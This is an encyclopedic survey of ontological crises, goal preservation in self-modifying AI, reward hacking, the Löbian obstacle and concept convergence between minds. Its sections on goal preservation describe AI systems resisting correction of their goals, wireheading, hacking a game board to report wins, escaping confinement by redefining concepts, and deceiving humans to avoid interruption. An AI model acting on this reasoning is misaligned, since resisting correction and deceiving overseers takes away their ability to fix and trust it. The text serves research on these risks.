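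A sensible designer would let the AI adopt theories outside a fixed set. The AI could then redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing its goal. But some of those nuclei are carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the common kind, and the old definition does not settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The entry compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which share some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in one another. In both cases, whoever updates the definition is also deciding what to value.

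### Keeping the everyday level

People have revised their physics many times without changing what they want from a chair. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain this by observing that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like chairs and people. Since nobody's values refer to quarks, discoveries about quarks don't change what people value. An AI with a similarly layered model could learn quantum physics and still know what a coin is.

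This deals with Dai's robot and most of the diamond case. But Demski and Garrabrant add that nobody has a good theory of how the levels fit together. Models at different levels can contradict each other, and it may be unclear which one to revise. In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant also leave open what happens to values if the high level itself changes radically. The hospital AI has this problem, because an everyday concept split in two without any new discovery in physics.

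Dai thought that people rely on the same protection. Their working model of the world contains themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and in it pain is almost a label attached to a person. When they learn physics, they keep this model and add rules for when to consult the equations. Dai called this "rather clever", because people don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. But he doubted that it would work in a future where people had vast numbers of copies of themselves, or merged into group minds with no clear boundaries.

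### Letting the parts inherit the value

Yudkowsky proposed a default rule in *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. If people learn that something they value consists of something else, they should feel about the new thing as they felt about the old. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could conclude that the universe contains no real heat, and despair. Or they could accept that heat is moving particles and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters.

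The rule is a moral recommendation and does not follow from physics or logic. Yudkowsky admits that an agent that stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued moving particles. He aims his argument at people who are still undecided, and he thinks they will find it strange to end up valuing nothing.

The rule works well when one old concept corresponds to one new one. It is less clear what to do if the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, which has a different physical basis. Sometimes the old theory was wrong. People who believed in caloric, the fluid of heat in Lavoisier's equation, might have decided that this fluid made warmth good. In Yudkowsky's view, they could go back to the feeling of warmth they had before the theory and start again from there, rather than look for the most similar fluid in the new theory.

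Going back also has risks. He notes that belief in souls God had created equal was important in the rise of opposition to slavery. Someone who discarded every moral view that grew out of a false belief might discard that opposition too. He leaves open how far back to go. The rule doesn't settle the hospital AI's case, because "alive" used to mean a working heart and a working brain together.

### Asking what the concept was for

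Kaj Sotala suggested that when a concept breaks down, people can look at the purpose it served. He argued that people form concepts largely because concepts help them get what they want, so they can revise a broken concept in whatever way best serves those wants. Ownership of land once seemed to include the air above it. When aeroplanes arrived, people noticed that a plane flying high enough did not harm the landowner, and that nobody could fly if every owner below had to agree, so they revised the concept. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location is not well defined in quantum mechanics still won't step out of a sixth-floor window, because the fall would hurt just as much.

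This proposal helps the hospital AI more than the others do. If the engineers wanted patients alive so that they could wake up and go home, the brain map is right. But the engineers may have had several purposes, and a family that wanted more time at the bedside might prefer the heart map. Some landowners presumably cared more about control than about air travel. The concepts in a purpose such as "wake up and go home" can also break down.

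Sotala hoped the method would stop an AI from escaping confinement by redefining "inside the box" in quantum terms. He thought the AI's rewards would have to stay tied to the classical picture people had in mind when they gave the order, though he could not say rigorously how to do this. If the rewards depended only on what the AI sensed, it could learn to produce the sensations without doing the job, which is the problem de Blanc saw in reward channels.

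### Keeping several successors at once

An agent might avoid choosing a single translation. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending those concepts beyond the point where they break down. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, he said that some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several. For example, the everyday idea of temperature led to both the physical quantity and the psychological study of how hot something feels.

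Armstrong's group built a test around pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", so an AI could learn to sort them by either feature. Later pictures have the wrong word on the face. The test requires the AI to notice that the two features no longer match and to produce both candidate goals. Armstrong concluded more generally that a picture has hundreds of features that might stop occurring together, and that the new, unlabelled pictures show which ones do.

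When nobody can say which candidate is right, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, so that an outcome which is terrible by either standard scores badly. Choosing the formula is another decision about values, because it can change which option wins. In the hospital example, averaging the expected utilities from the two maps gives treatment A 0.725 and treatment B 0.70, so A wins. Adding their logarithms instead gives −0.74 for A and −0.71 for B, so B wins.

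The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder case. Someone wants a large bank balance, but one possible extension of that wish reverses it once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. The two versions of the wish would then be opposites, and no compromise would satisfy both. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour suggests them. He agreed that cautious combination fails for truly opposed values and described it as a placeholder for a better method.

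### The pointers problem

De Blanc's program had complete copies of both models, but an AI that tries to serve people has no complete copy of what is in their heads. John Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that this makes it hard even to say what the AI should try to learn.

A latent variable is something a model infers rather than observes directly, such as a tree behind a pattern of light, or a stranger's happiness. Wentworth observed that human values are mostly about latent variables. People want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy, even if they will never meet them. So the AI should aim at the real state of what people care about, but that may exist only in the human's model. If someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as success. An AI that adopts the human's model will make bad predictions, and one that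 uses its own may find nothing in it that matches what the human cares about.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagined an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Most people would not notice a massacre in a remote country unless the pictures showed it. They would mark down only the worlds where they saw mass graves, and the AI might conclude that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

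Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, solved part of the problem by finding exact conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. They assume that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variables account for everything the two sets have in common. Alice can then be sure that her concept Λ is a function of Bob's latent variables, whatever those are, if and only if it meets two conditions:

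- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: anyone could work out Λ from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. It can be determined from any large sample, and once it is known, the details of one sample give no information about those of a distant one. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's concept must be recoverable from whichever he uses. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

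In the hospital example, "alive" met both conditions before ventilators were introduced, with a heart monitor as X₁ and a brain scan as X₂. Either instrument was enough to tell who was alive. Afterwards, a brain scan showing no activity no longer revealed whether the heart was beating, and the guarantee failed for the patients whose status was in doubt. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some sets of observations have no concept that meets the conditions. Some researchers expect good models to converge on the same concepts, which would make failures rare. Even where the guarantee holds, it means only that Bob's model contains the information, which somebody still has to find.

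An AI that found the right concept could still misuse it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an AI that has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences, and does so by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) treats this as a separate problem that would remain even after someone solved the mismatch between concepts.

### How people cope when a valued concept dissolves

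*Ontological crisis*, a LessWrong wiki entry, gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example, since believers who lose their faith may find that their goals no longer make sense and have to rebuild them. Dai thought this a mild case at most. Someone who removes God from their picture of the world still has themselves, other people and physical objects in it, and most of what they cared about involved those. The same applies to a father who stops believing in souls, since his daughter is still part of his picture of the world.

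A mild change in concepts can still be painful. One reader of Dai's post said he was depressed for about two weeks after he gave up the belief that the universe has a meaning. He then decided that he cared about things simply because he was built to care, and said he now loved life. Another reader noted that when people are told that humans are physical systems, some deny it and others change what they mean by free will. These are anecdotes from an unusual group, but they suggest that human values often survive the loss of the theory behind them.

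Losing the idea of a bounded self would be more disruptive than losing the idea of an unchanging one. Buddhist teaching denies that there is an unchanging self but accepts a continuous stream of mental events, so a believer still has a future to plan for. But if copying could turn one voter into a thousand, "one person, one vote" might mean a thousand votes or a thousandth of a vote each, and nobody has had to decide which. AI systems already run as many copies at once. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, worries that people are still training them to think of themselves as single, bounded individuals, with human fears about isolation and death that they don't need to share.

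People have a protection that a self-modifying AI might lack. Yudkowsky points out in his Arbital entry that someone who becomes convinced that warmth is worthless cannot delete the feeling of warmth. The feeling may later lead them to reject that belief. An AI that could edit its own values might act on the mistaken belief at once and remove whatever would have led it to reconsider.

### What remains for trained networks

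One objection is that today's AI systems do not work like de Blanc's agent, because nobody writes a utility function into a neural network. Training shapes the network's concepts and behaviour together, so the network has no separate list of goals that could stop matching its model of the world. It will also produce some output for any input, so it will not crash as the coin-collecting robot did.

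That removes the crisis in its original form, but people still have to worry about which successor concept a network will use. A network that encountered its first ventilated patient would treat the patient as alive or as dead without reporting that it had made a choice. Something similar happened in experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained agents ran skilfully past it to the right-hand wall. Their concepts had not changed, but training had never distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a proprietary algorithm for concept extrapolation fixed the fault. The algorithm can learn from unlabelled examples, but this helps only when somebody can supply examples that distinguish the possible goals.

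Developers might hope to catch such problems by asking the system what it has found. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports contain no measurement of sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about sunshine against the truth. One possible AI gives its honest best guess, while another gives whatever answer the graders would mark as correct. Both can earn perfect marks in training, even if the graders make no mistakes there, but they may later give different answers to a question the graders would get wrong.

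Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI. They do not show that the dishonest one is likely, and their result does not rule out methods that examine the network's internals. To use such a method on the hospital AI, developers would have to find the pattern of activations that stands for a living patient, and find it again whenever further training changed it.

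## The argument that a self-modifying AI would protect its goals

An AI that can change its own goals may have a strong reason not to, provided the goals still make sense in its current model of the world. It has to judge a change before making it, and it can judge only by its current goals. Suppose an AI wants to cure malaria and considers an edit that would make it want to write poetry instead. It predicts that the edited version would write poems while people kept dying of malaria. That outcome is bad by its current goals, so it rejects the edit. The edited version would be satisfied with its poems, but that satisfaction gives the current AI no reason to make the edit.

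Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 essay gave Roden the idea of a hyperplastic agent, set out this argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. He expected such risks to make an AI careful, because a faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, but a subtle mistake in its goals would harm it for just as long. It would therefore want to study itself in detail and write its goals down explicitly before it edited anything.

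Omohundro called goal preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. He thought trying to stop an AI from modifying itself would be hopeless. If its designers forbade it to edit its own code, it could build another program to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit the new layer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and limited it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent changes its subgoals all the time. The malaria AI might drop a vaccine project after a failed trial because it still wants to cure malaria. Bostrom thought keeping final goals could matter more to software than survival does, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to keep running,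 as long as some copy has the same goals.

### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage space if it never expects to use that part. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. Or it might change its goals to influence others. If potential partners can inspect an AI's goals, for example, the AI might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they will trade with it.

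In all these cases the change serves the agent's old goals, so the basic argument still holds. But the new goal may outlast its purpose. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that makes itself value retaliation in order to deter attackers. If someone attacks anyway, the agent will retaliate even when saving its resources would better serve its original goals. An AI can therefore end up with goals that it would once have rejected, through a series of changes that each looked sensible at the time.

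Bostrom also observed that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those goals are. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, without yet caring much about children. The decision may serve a value the person already holds, such as wanting to be a parent, but this is hard to tell because people have no explicit utility function.

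### Improvement by the AI's own standard

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with flawed goals would not necessarily correct them as it became more intelligent. They think an AI able to edit itself would probably do so, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, but it would fix only what it regarded as a flaw. An AI that does not care about human welfare probably does not care about its own lack of concern either, so it would see nothing to fix.

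Yudkowsky and Soares compare a self-modifying AI to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, and probably more dangerous as a result. Some people do grow kinder as they learn more about themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to motives those people already had. For example, someone torn between spite and reconciliation may choose reconciliation after some thought, but an AI might have no such conflict to resolve.

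They also warn that good goals might not last. An AI that started with something like human curiosity might decide on reflection to replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of information. The goal-preservation argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a single, consistent utility function. If an AI has several conflicting drives, it may be unable to keep them all. The outcome then depends on which drives have the most influence while it edits itself, and Omohundro's argument gives no way to predict that.

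### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent the argument applies to. In their model, an agent makes two choices at every step. It chooses an action in the world, and it chooses either the policy that will pick its next action or the utility function that the next policy will serve. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The agent values a future by adding up the utility of each step, with later steps counting for less:

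u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Each u and the discount factor γ are between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Everitt and colleagues defined three agents that differ in how they calculate this sum:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step using the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in charge whatever it edits.
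- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts that the edited version will be making the decisions.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Invented numbers can illustrate how the three agents would respond. Suppose a win has a utility of 1, any other result has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. The AI now wins 60 per cent of its games, but it would win only 5 per cent after the edit because it would no longer care how it played. The table gives the value of all the games that follow the decision.

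| Agent | Value if it leaves its goal alone | Value if it makes the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | Leaves its goal alone |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is always an optimal choice. After the change, the agent might care only about staying on to enjoy its perfect scores, or it might equally not care whether anyone shut it down. An ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid an edit, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

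A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only ever replace it with policies that do equally well by its original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. The agent gives every possible observation some chance of happening, so switching to a successor that would respond badly to any of them has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An optimal agent would therefore not pick that successor, and the same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent can still make harmless edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations.

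The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modified itself only if doing so strictly increased its expected value, which rules out pointless edits by definition. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that a realistic agent makes no harmful edits even if it chooses arbitrarily between equally valued options.

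Omohundro's argument therefore requires an agent that foresees what its edits will do and judges the results by its present goals. In the model, the agent has this foresight and can also choose perfectly. Roden denied that a hyperplastic agent could have such foresight about its own beliefs and desires. The theorem does not refute his claim, because it assumes that the agent has this foresight.

The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess player would not rewrite its utility function. But if that function measures the reward signal it receives, the player might still hack the program that runs the board and make it report a win every time.

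Goal preservation is a serious problem for designers who make a mistake. Suppose they forgot to penalise a chess-playing agent for cheating and want to add a penalty later. A realistic agent would predict that it would win fewer games after the correction, so Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist. They infer this from their theorem, since their model does not let anyone else edit the agent. They expect a similar problem if designers want the agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value. A realistic agent would prefer to modify itself to stop learning, because it would then keep its present utility function.

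### Small errors that grow

No real AI will choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study slightly imperfect agents. It finds that imperfect choices, unlike imperfect knowledge, can lead to much greater losses over time.

An ε-optimiser is an agent whose plan is worth at most ε less than the best possible plan. This seems harmless when ε is small, but discounting makes distant losses look small too. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent makes its plan at step 1. It can therefore accept a loss at step t as large as

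ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This limit grows exponentially with t.

Tětek and colleagues proved that the limit is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes close to it. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, their agent does useful work for 44 steps, replacing itself each time with a slightly different version. From step 45 onwards, every version does nothing useful, so the plan is worth nothing from that point. Judged from the first step, however, it is worth 9.90 out of a possible 10, which is within the allowed error.

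This failure could not happen to an agent that could not modify itself and that came within 0.1 of the best result in every situation it met. At step 45 that agent would have to choose again, and it would lose 10 by doing nothing. But by then the self-modifying agent has handed control to a successor that need not come within 0.1 of the best result.

The table compares the greatest possible losses for three kinds of error, again with γ at 0.9. The sizes of the errors are invented.

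| Error | Greatest loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Plan falls short of the best by up to 0.1 | 0.1 at step 1, 0.29 at step 11, 1.0 at step 23, 10 by step 45 |
| Utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 0.2 at every step |
| Predicted chances are wrong by up to one percentage point | 1.65 at every step |

An agent with slightly wrong goals or beliefs does not get worse over time, because it still chooses perfectly by its own standards. It never adopts a successor that looks worse to it, and its judgment of what is worse is nearly right. Tětek and colleagues found the same for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. The result is less comforting when the original error is large, because the agent will not correct that error. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.5 at each step, the possible loss is already 10 at the start.

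These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that an ordinary imperfect agent would behave like the one that stops after 44 steps. The decay also takes longer when the agent cares more about the distant future. With γ at 0.99 and the same ε, losing everything could take nearly 700 steps. Tětek and colleagues assume that no human steps in to correct the agent, and they leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. Still, they show that an almost perfectly rational agent can eventually lose the goals that a perfectly rational agent would keep.

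### Edits that damage the ability to learn

An AI might keep its goals and perform well while losing its ability to take in corrections, because an edit that improves its performance now may weaken the conditions that let it learn reliably from new examples. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls this conflict the utility–learning tension.

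The conflict depends on capacity, which measures how many examples a family of rules can fit whatever their labels are. Straight lines on a page can separate three suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way, but they can't do this for any four points, so the capacity of straight lines is three. A family with low capacity can fit a set of examples only if they follow a fairly simple pattern, so a good fit is informative about new cases. If a family can fit any labels on a thousand examples, a rule from it can fit a hundred corrections perfectly and still be just as wrong about the next case.

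A self-modifying agent can switch to a richer family of rules whenever this improves its results. Under learning theory, some agents are guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever process generates them. A self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single fixed limit bounds the capacity of every version it could become. Wang and colleagues therefore support a "two-gate" rule, under which an agent may adopt an edit only if the edit passes a performance test and preserves the agent's ability to learn.

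A system can still learn when the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Large neural networks, for example, have enough capacity to memorise random labels for their whole training set, yet they usually learn real patterns when the labels are real.

Wang and colleagues describe more specific ways an agent could become impossible to correct without intending to resist. It might discard the internal features it needs to represent deception or consent because they don't improve its score. After this conceptual change, it would see later corrections about deception as a list of unrelated exceptions. It might gradually reduce the weight its learning rule gives to human feedback compared with task rewards. Or it might come to reject any future edit that would make it easier to correct.

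Their experiment provides only slight support. They trained a small classifier on artificial data, stopping one version after a fixed number of updates and giving another more than twice as many. Accuracy hardly changed, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent, but the gap between the model's error on new data and on its training data nearly doubled. They then gave both versions the same small set of corrections. The version with extra training improved by 0.0044 and the other by 0.0050, but results within each group typically varied by more than 0.003, so the difference could easily be chance. The extra training also came from the researchers, not from the program modifying itself.

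Their practical advice does not depend on the experiment. A gate can protect an AI's ability to learn only if the AI cannot edit the gate. According to the goal-preservation argument, an AI might want to edit it, because if corrections are likely to change what the AI pursues, its present goals give it a reason to make itself harder to correct.

### Rice's theorem and the next version

In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (2017), David Jilk argued that an AI cannot both improve itself and guarantee that its purposes will survive. He based this on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

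Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program does, such as "it outputs 7 for every input". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof relies on Turing's discovery that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program P, we can build a new one that runs P and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 if and only if P stops, so a perfect test for outputting 7 could also be used to test whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

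Jilk concluded that an AI cannot, in general, show by computation that its next version keeps any of its functional properties, including its purposes. But Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, a program whose only instruction is "output 7" can be proved to output 7. An AI can restrict itself to successors built so that a proof is possible and reject all others, including some that would have been safe. Programmers already work this way. The CompCert compiler, which translates programs into machine code, comes with a computer-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does.

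Jilk accepted that special-purpose proofs are sometimes possible, particularly for small changes, but replied that something has to check the proof, something else has to check the checker, and so on without end. This regress does limit certainty, but it applies to all of mathematics and does not follow from Rice's theorem. A proof checker can be short enough for people to examine line by line, and it can stay the same while the rest of the system changes, so the risk that it contains an error need not grow with each new version.

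Jilk's case is stronger for the parts of an AI that nobody can describe formally. A proof needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, and nobody can write one for "cares about human welfare". He also held that an AI cannot formally verify improvements to its physical components, such as faster transistors, or to any parts of itself that involve chance or learn from measurements of the physical world. He added that designers cannot solve the problem by isolating and protecting the utility function, because it has to work with the parts of the system that measure results and choose actions. A change to those parts can change what the AI pursues even if the function stays the same.

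He also argued by analogy with ordinary software. Developers can add to a program for years while keeping it compatible with old data, but the workarounds pile up until a redesign becomes worthwhile, and old data may behave differently in the new design. He expected a self-improving AI to face the same choice between workarounds and redesign from time to time. He gave the example of a neural network, where suddenly adding units changes the network's behaviour unpredictably if nobody knows the right starting weights for them.

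That example is weaker than it looks. If engineers set the weights leading out of the new units to zero, those units contribute nothing at first, so a simple network of the kind described earlier behaves exactly as it did before. Its behaviour changes only once training adjusts those weights, which engineers can do gradually, testing as they go. A switch to an entirely different design would still carry the risk he describes.

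Jilk concluded that an AI would have to decide how much change in its purposes to accept, and that this would force it to question its values. He also thought it would do so in a recognisably human way, because he expected any self-improving AI to need human-like concepts. But an agent can weigh the risk using the goals it already has. Suppose the realistic chess player could buy an upgrade that raised its share of wins from 60 to 90 per cent, with a probability p of wrecking its goal and leaving it to win only 5 per cent. The upgrade would be worth

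9(1 − p) + 0.5p

compared with 6 for staying as it is. The chess player should accept any p below about 35 per cent, and it has not questioned the value of winning at any point. So an agent that fully intends to protect its goals may still gamble with them. If it accepted ten upgrades that each carried a 5 per cent risk, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through them with its goal intact.

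### The Löbian obstacle

Proof has another limit, even for an AI built entirely for provability. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this limit in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an AI acts only when its logical system, T, proves that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The AI can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor will face situations that nobody has foreseen. It would have to argue more generally that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

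The difficulty is the claim that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, concerns this kind of claim. With □X standing for "T proves X", it is:

If T proves (□X → X), then T proves X.

If T could prove □X → X for every statement X, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T can't prove 0 = 1, so the AI can't use T to show that T is trustworthy in general. This means it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It also can't confirm that its own present reasoning is sound, as Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013).

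If the AI used a stronger system that includes the assumption that everything T proves is true, it could approve a successor that uses T. But that successor could approve only one that uses a weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. Weaver himself suggests letting the new agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying AI could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

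The obstacle also affects common formal models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics widely used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can reason about statements that refer to themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid this inconsistency.

An AI can avoid much of the difficulty by proving only that an upgrade makes its choices no worse, without having to prove that they are good. Suppose the successor differs only in having a faster way of sorting lists. The AI can prove that the old and new sorting routines always give the same result, and therefore that its successor will make the same choices it would have made itself. This doesn't require proving that T is trustworthy. Such a proof is enough for upgrades that speed up existing reasoning, but not for a successor that reasons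 in a new way, which is where the largest improvements might come from.

Most current AI systems do not require proofs before they act. A system that works with probabilities could trust a successor because it had passed many tests, much as people trust colleagues without proof that they are never wrong. Such a system would avoid this form of the Löbian obstacle, but each handover would still carry some risk of error, and Tětek and colleagues showed how far small errors can grow.

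## The argument that an AI's concepts will stay close to ours

Four arguments suggest that an AI would still classify things much as people do, even after rewriting most of its own code. One starts from the knowledge an AI needs to improve itself, and another from the structure of the world that every mind has to learn about. The other two come from the philosophy of language. The arguments are independent, and they differ in what they suggest would be preserved.

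### An AI that has to learn from people

In a 2017 paper, Jilk doubted that an AI can verify its successors, but he also made a more hopeful argument. He asked what an AI would need to keep improving itself without people being able to stop it. Each version would have to design the next without human help and keep people from interrupting the work. He argued that both tasks require a "conceptual-linguistic faculty" much like the human one.

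This faculty connects words with what Jilk calls semantic contents, which build up through perception and action. Each can bring the other to mind. The sight of a bank can evoke the word "bank", and the word can evoke the look and echo of a marble lobby. Semantic contents overlap, vary in strength and shift with context, and people use them to imagine what would happen if they took a particular action.

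An AI needs the faculty for design work because people keep most of their knowledge in words, diagrams and tools. Even an AI that has every equation of physics, with a full explanation of each, has to know what counts as light, recognise the instruments that measure it, and tell a textbook from a poem before it can use the speed of light. Without the faculty, Jilk thought, it would have to rediscover much of science by trial and error, which took humans about 100,000 years. To avoid interruption, it would also have to predict what people might try, including deception. His example is how carefully the Allies hid that they had broken the Enigma code.

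In 2017 Jilk wrote that no AI had such a faculty and that building one seemed to require at least one scientific breakthrough. Deep learning systems could label pictures, but their labels did not affect one another, and the systems worked only from picture to label. Older programs such as Cyc connected words to other words but not to anything in the world.

That description no longer fits. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June of the same year. In a transformer, the representation of each word depends on the words around it, so "bank" produces different activations next to "river" than next to "mortgage". Current models also describe pictures and produce them from descriptions. Jilk proposed several tests for the faculty, such as whether a word activates related words and contents, and whether a system can flexibly apply what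 it reads to actions in the physical world. Today's models pass most of them, though the last is harder to judge because the models do most of their work on computers. Perception is a weak point. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, link trouble translating between visual and linguistic representations to some failures on tasks that people find simple.

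Jilk expected the faculty to be a warning sign that superintelligence was close. Models have had much of it for several years, and no uncontrolled self-improvement has followed so far. This makes the faculty a poor warning sign, though it does not refute Jilk, who called the faculty necessary but not sufficient. His point about human knowledge has held up better, because the leading systems that now help with AI research learned largely from human writing.

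The argument's main weakness is that an AI can understand a concept without thinking with it. A historian of chemistry has to understand phlogiston to follow Stahl's reasoning and predict how his followers would answer a critic, but she doesn't use the concept to explain fire herself. Jilk conceded much of this. He accepted that an AI might treat the faculty as one tool among several, do most of its thinking in other ways, and ignore the faculty's conclusions. Once an AI had absorbed human science and people could no longer interfere, it would also have little practical reason to keep human concepts.

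Because of this faculty, Jilk also expected a self-improving AI to question its values much as a person would. It would form a concept of itself, either by noticing which events its actions control or by reading about selves in human books. That concept would include its purposes, so the AI could ask whether a successor would share them. A language model can already write such questions. But being able to question a value gives an agent no reason to drop it, and someone can write thoughtfully about a value without acting on it.

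### Why different minds might find the same concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds in the same surroundings will arrive at roughly the same ones, even if an AI does not learn from people. A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's, but it does not show that agents will use such concepts.

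Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect an AI's concepts to stay close to ours. The first draws on an example. If a loaded die is rolled 1,000 times, the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of its bias, and once someone knows the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help them predict the other. The bias is the least information that accounts for everything the two batches share, so a gambler with a small notebook would record it instead of the rolls. It is also the most that can be learned about both batches from either one alone, so a gambler who expected to miss half the rolls would rely on it too. Minds with limited memory and incomplete senses have similar reasons to rely on such summaries. The second reason is that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the likely meanings before they hear it.

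This reasoning is weaker for an AI that is very unlike a baby. A system with ample memory has less need to summarise. The theorem also assumes that two agents make the same predictions about the same observations. It would not apply to an AI with different sensors or much better predictions.

### How to compare two networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks' representations are becoming more alike as the networks improve, because they all come to represent the same world. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because it treats pictures and text as different shadows of one world.

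Since the same direction can stand for different things in separately trained networks, researchers compare which things each network places close together. Suppose they have n pictures with captions, and they give the pictures to an image network A and the captions to a language network B. For each item i, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

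(1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

An image network might place a whale near a shark and a submarine, while a language network places it near a dolphin and a seal. Identical neighbor lists score 1, and random lists score about k/n.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours across models. Better language models scored higher when compared with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16. This means that on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, compared with about one in a hundred by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score meant strong similarity with some noise or a large remaining difference.

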